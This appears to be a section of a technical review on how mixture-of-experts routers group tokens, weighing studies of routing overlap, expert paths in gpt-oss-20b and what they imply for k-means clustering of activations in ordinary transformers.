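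Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that similar activations must reach similar experts. A linear router can stretch the distance between two activations only by a limited factor. If that factor is 2 and the activations are 0.1 apart, no expert's score can differ by more than 0.2. Their proof gives a tighter limit by focusing on the directions in which the activations vary most. In token pairs from five models, similar activations always received similar scores, as expected.

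The proof covers the scores but not the final choice of experts. If the last expert chosen scores more than 0.4 above the next, two tokens whose scores differ by at most 0.2 will go to the same experts. If that gap is tiny, almost identical tokens can go to different experts. The router has this problem because it draws borders in a continuum, as k-means does.

The researchers' measurements show that the converse fails, because very different activations can receive the same scores. For example, a router that uses only the first of two coordinates gives (3, 5) and (3, −5) the same scores. In gpt-oss-20b, an activation has 2,880 numbers and a layer has 32 experts, so at least 2,848 independent directions have no effect on the scores. The abstract calls similar activations both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but this result supports only sufficiency.

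Some of the grouping also comes from a load-balancing term that developers often add to the training objective so that no expert goes unused. Wang and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, this term pushes the router to ignore any component that all activations share. The effect resembles centring the activations before comparing centroids. They found signs of this effect in gpt-oss-20b, but not in a model trained without the term. Load balancing could also split a natural group among several experts, just as an unsuitable K splits one among several clusters.

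### What the routing groups have in common

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested whether routing depends on a word's meaning. They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences in which both sentences contained the same word, in either the same sense or different senses. For example, "carry" can refer to transporting camping gear or to sound travelling over water.

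If each token uses k of N experts, two random choices share k²/N experts on average. Olson and colleagues correct the observed overlap o for this:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token shares. Two tokens would have an average of 0.25 of the 256 experts in common by chance. If they have four in common, their score is (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.48. In all six models, the overlap was higher when the word kept its sense, and the difference was clearest in the middle layers. The effect was statistically reliable but small, typically a few hundredths on a scale where 1 is complete overlap.

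*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a more dramatic example. The experts chosen for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" had a Jaccard overlap of 14.3% at the first two routing steps, which the paper describes as a divergence of 86%. But a Jaccard index of one seventh means that the two tokens shared a quarter of their experts and differed in the other 75%. A single pair also doesn't show how far the routes would diverge if the meaning stayed the same. Olson and colleagues provide that comparison.

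Wang and colleagues found that routing can be hard to interpret even when the content is clear. They passed solutions to 30 competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the experts that handled most of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem by two different language models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than one language model's solutions to different problems did. Which language model wrote a solution apparently affected the routing as much as the mathematics did.

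Which inputs group together can also depend on whether the model is reading or writing. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. Their routes separated once the model began to write an answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the late layers were preparing the opening words of the response, which are similar for most prompts. An analyst who looked only at the routes taken during reading might conclude that the model no longer distinguished the two topics.

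### Paths through the experts

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* argues that a single expert is the wrong unit to interpret. An expert receives tokens with many unrelated meanings, but the sequence of experts a token passes through is much more specific. The researchers ran about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and recorded the highest-scoring expert at each layer from 8 to 16. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

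*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons inside experts often respond to a single concept, more cleanly than neurons in ordinary models. An expert can still receive a mixed group of tokens and contain individual neurons that separate them.

The paths are specific partly because so many are possible. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, far more than the ten million tokens. Sharing a path is a strict criterion for similarity because it requires two tokens to go to the same expert at all nine layers, so it would be surprising if they had nothing in common.

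The more important experiment separates what the router can read from what it cannot. At each layer, the researchers split the activation into two parts at right angles:

h = h_visible + h_blind

The visible part of each activation lies in the directions that affect the router's scores, and the blind part is everything else. The researchers ran k-means with K = 32 at each layer, separately for each part and for the whole activation, and grouped tokens that had the same cluster path across layers 8 to 16. For each kind of path, they drew 100 groups, took ten tokens from each, and discarded the few groups that failed an automated check for interpretability.

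| Activations clustered | Different tokens among ten |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Blind part | 1.1 |
| Whole activation | 1.4 |

At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in every case, even in the part of the activation that cannot influence routing, so interpretability alone gives no reason to prefer one kind of path. Paths from the whole activation mostly grouped repetitions of one token, such as ten copies of the same word, while paths from the visible part grouped different words with a similar role.

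But the visible part has at most 32 dimensions, which could explain some of the variety. Clustering any small part of the activation discards detail, which tends to mix different tokens. The researchers report no comparison with 32 random directions. If k-means on random directions also produced groups with about four different tokens, the result would have little to do with the router.

The same difficulty affects the claim that the routing signal "rotates" between layers while the rest stays stable. The blind part's cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was mostly 0.75 to 0.90, and the visible part's was considerably lower. But each layer's router reads its own set of directions, so a token's visible part would change from one layer to the next even if its activation stayed the same. The blind part contains nearly all the dimensions and can hardly change unless the whole activation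 does. Routing a token to a different expert at the next layer is therefore not evidence that its representation has changed.

Classifiers trained to predict the choice of expert give stronger support for a division of labour. Classifiers given the visible part predicted the current layer's expert about 99% of the time, as expected, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Those given the blind part predicted the next layer's expert 65% to 75% of the time, so the next router evidently uses information that the current one does not.

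### What routing implies for clusters in ordinary networks

Mixture-of-experts models show that a transformer can work with discrete groups, but they don't show that k-means finds the groups a model uses. An ordinary transformer has no router, and its MLP usually has more neurons than the activation has dimensions. The MLP can therefore read every direction, so the split into visible and blind parts has no direct equivalent. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* suggests that ordinary models may also separate what to compute from what to compute on, but it does not test this.

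Its k-means results still give analysts reason for caution, because the clusters of whole activations mainly followed token identity, although routing in the middle layers depended little on it. A later component may use a much smaller part of the activation than the part that dominates the clusters. When Smigaj or the BERT researchers find that words group by grammar at some layer, the grouping may be correct even if the next layer acts on a different distinction.

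Mixture-of-experts models could help measure how serious this problem is, because they offer a partition that researchers know the model uses. An analyst could run k-means on the activations just before a router, count how many tokens from each cluster go to each expert, and calculate the adjusted Rand index from those counts. A low score would mean that k-means can miss a division the model relies on. The k-means experiment used 32 clusters to match the 32 experts, but the researchers did not report the overlap between clusters and experts.

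In an ordinary network, the analyst has to test the borders between clusters by moving one activation a short distance across a border, moving another the same distance within a cluster, and comparing how much the output changes. If crossing the border has no larger effect over many such pairs, the network probably processes the two clusters as parts of a continuum.
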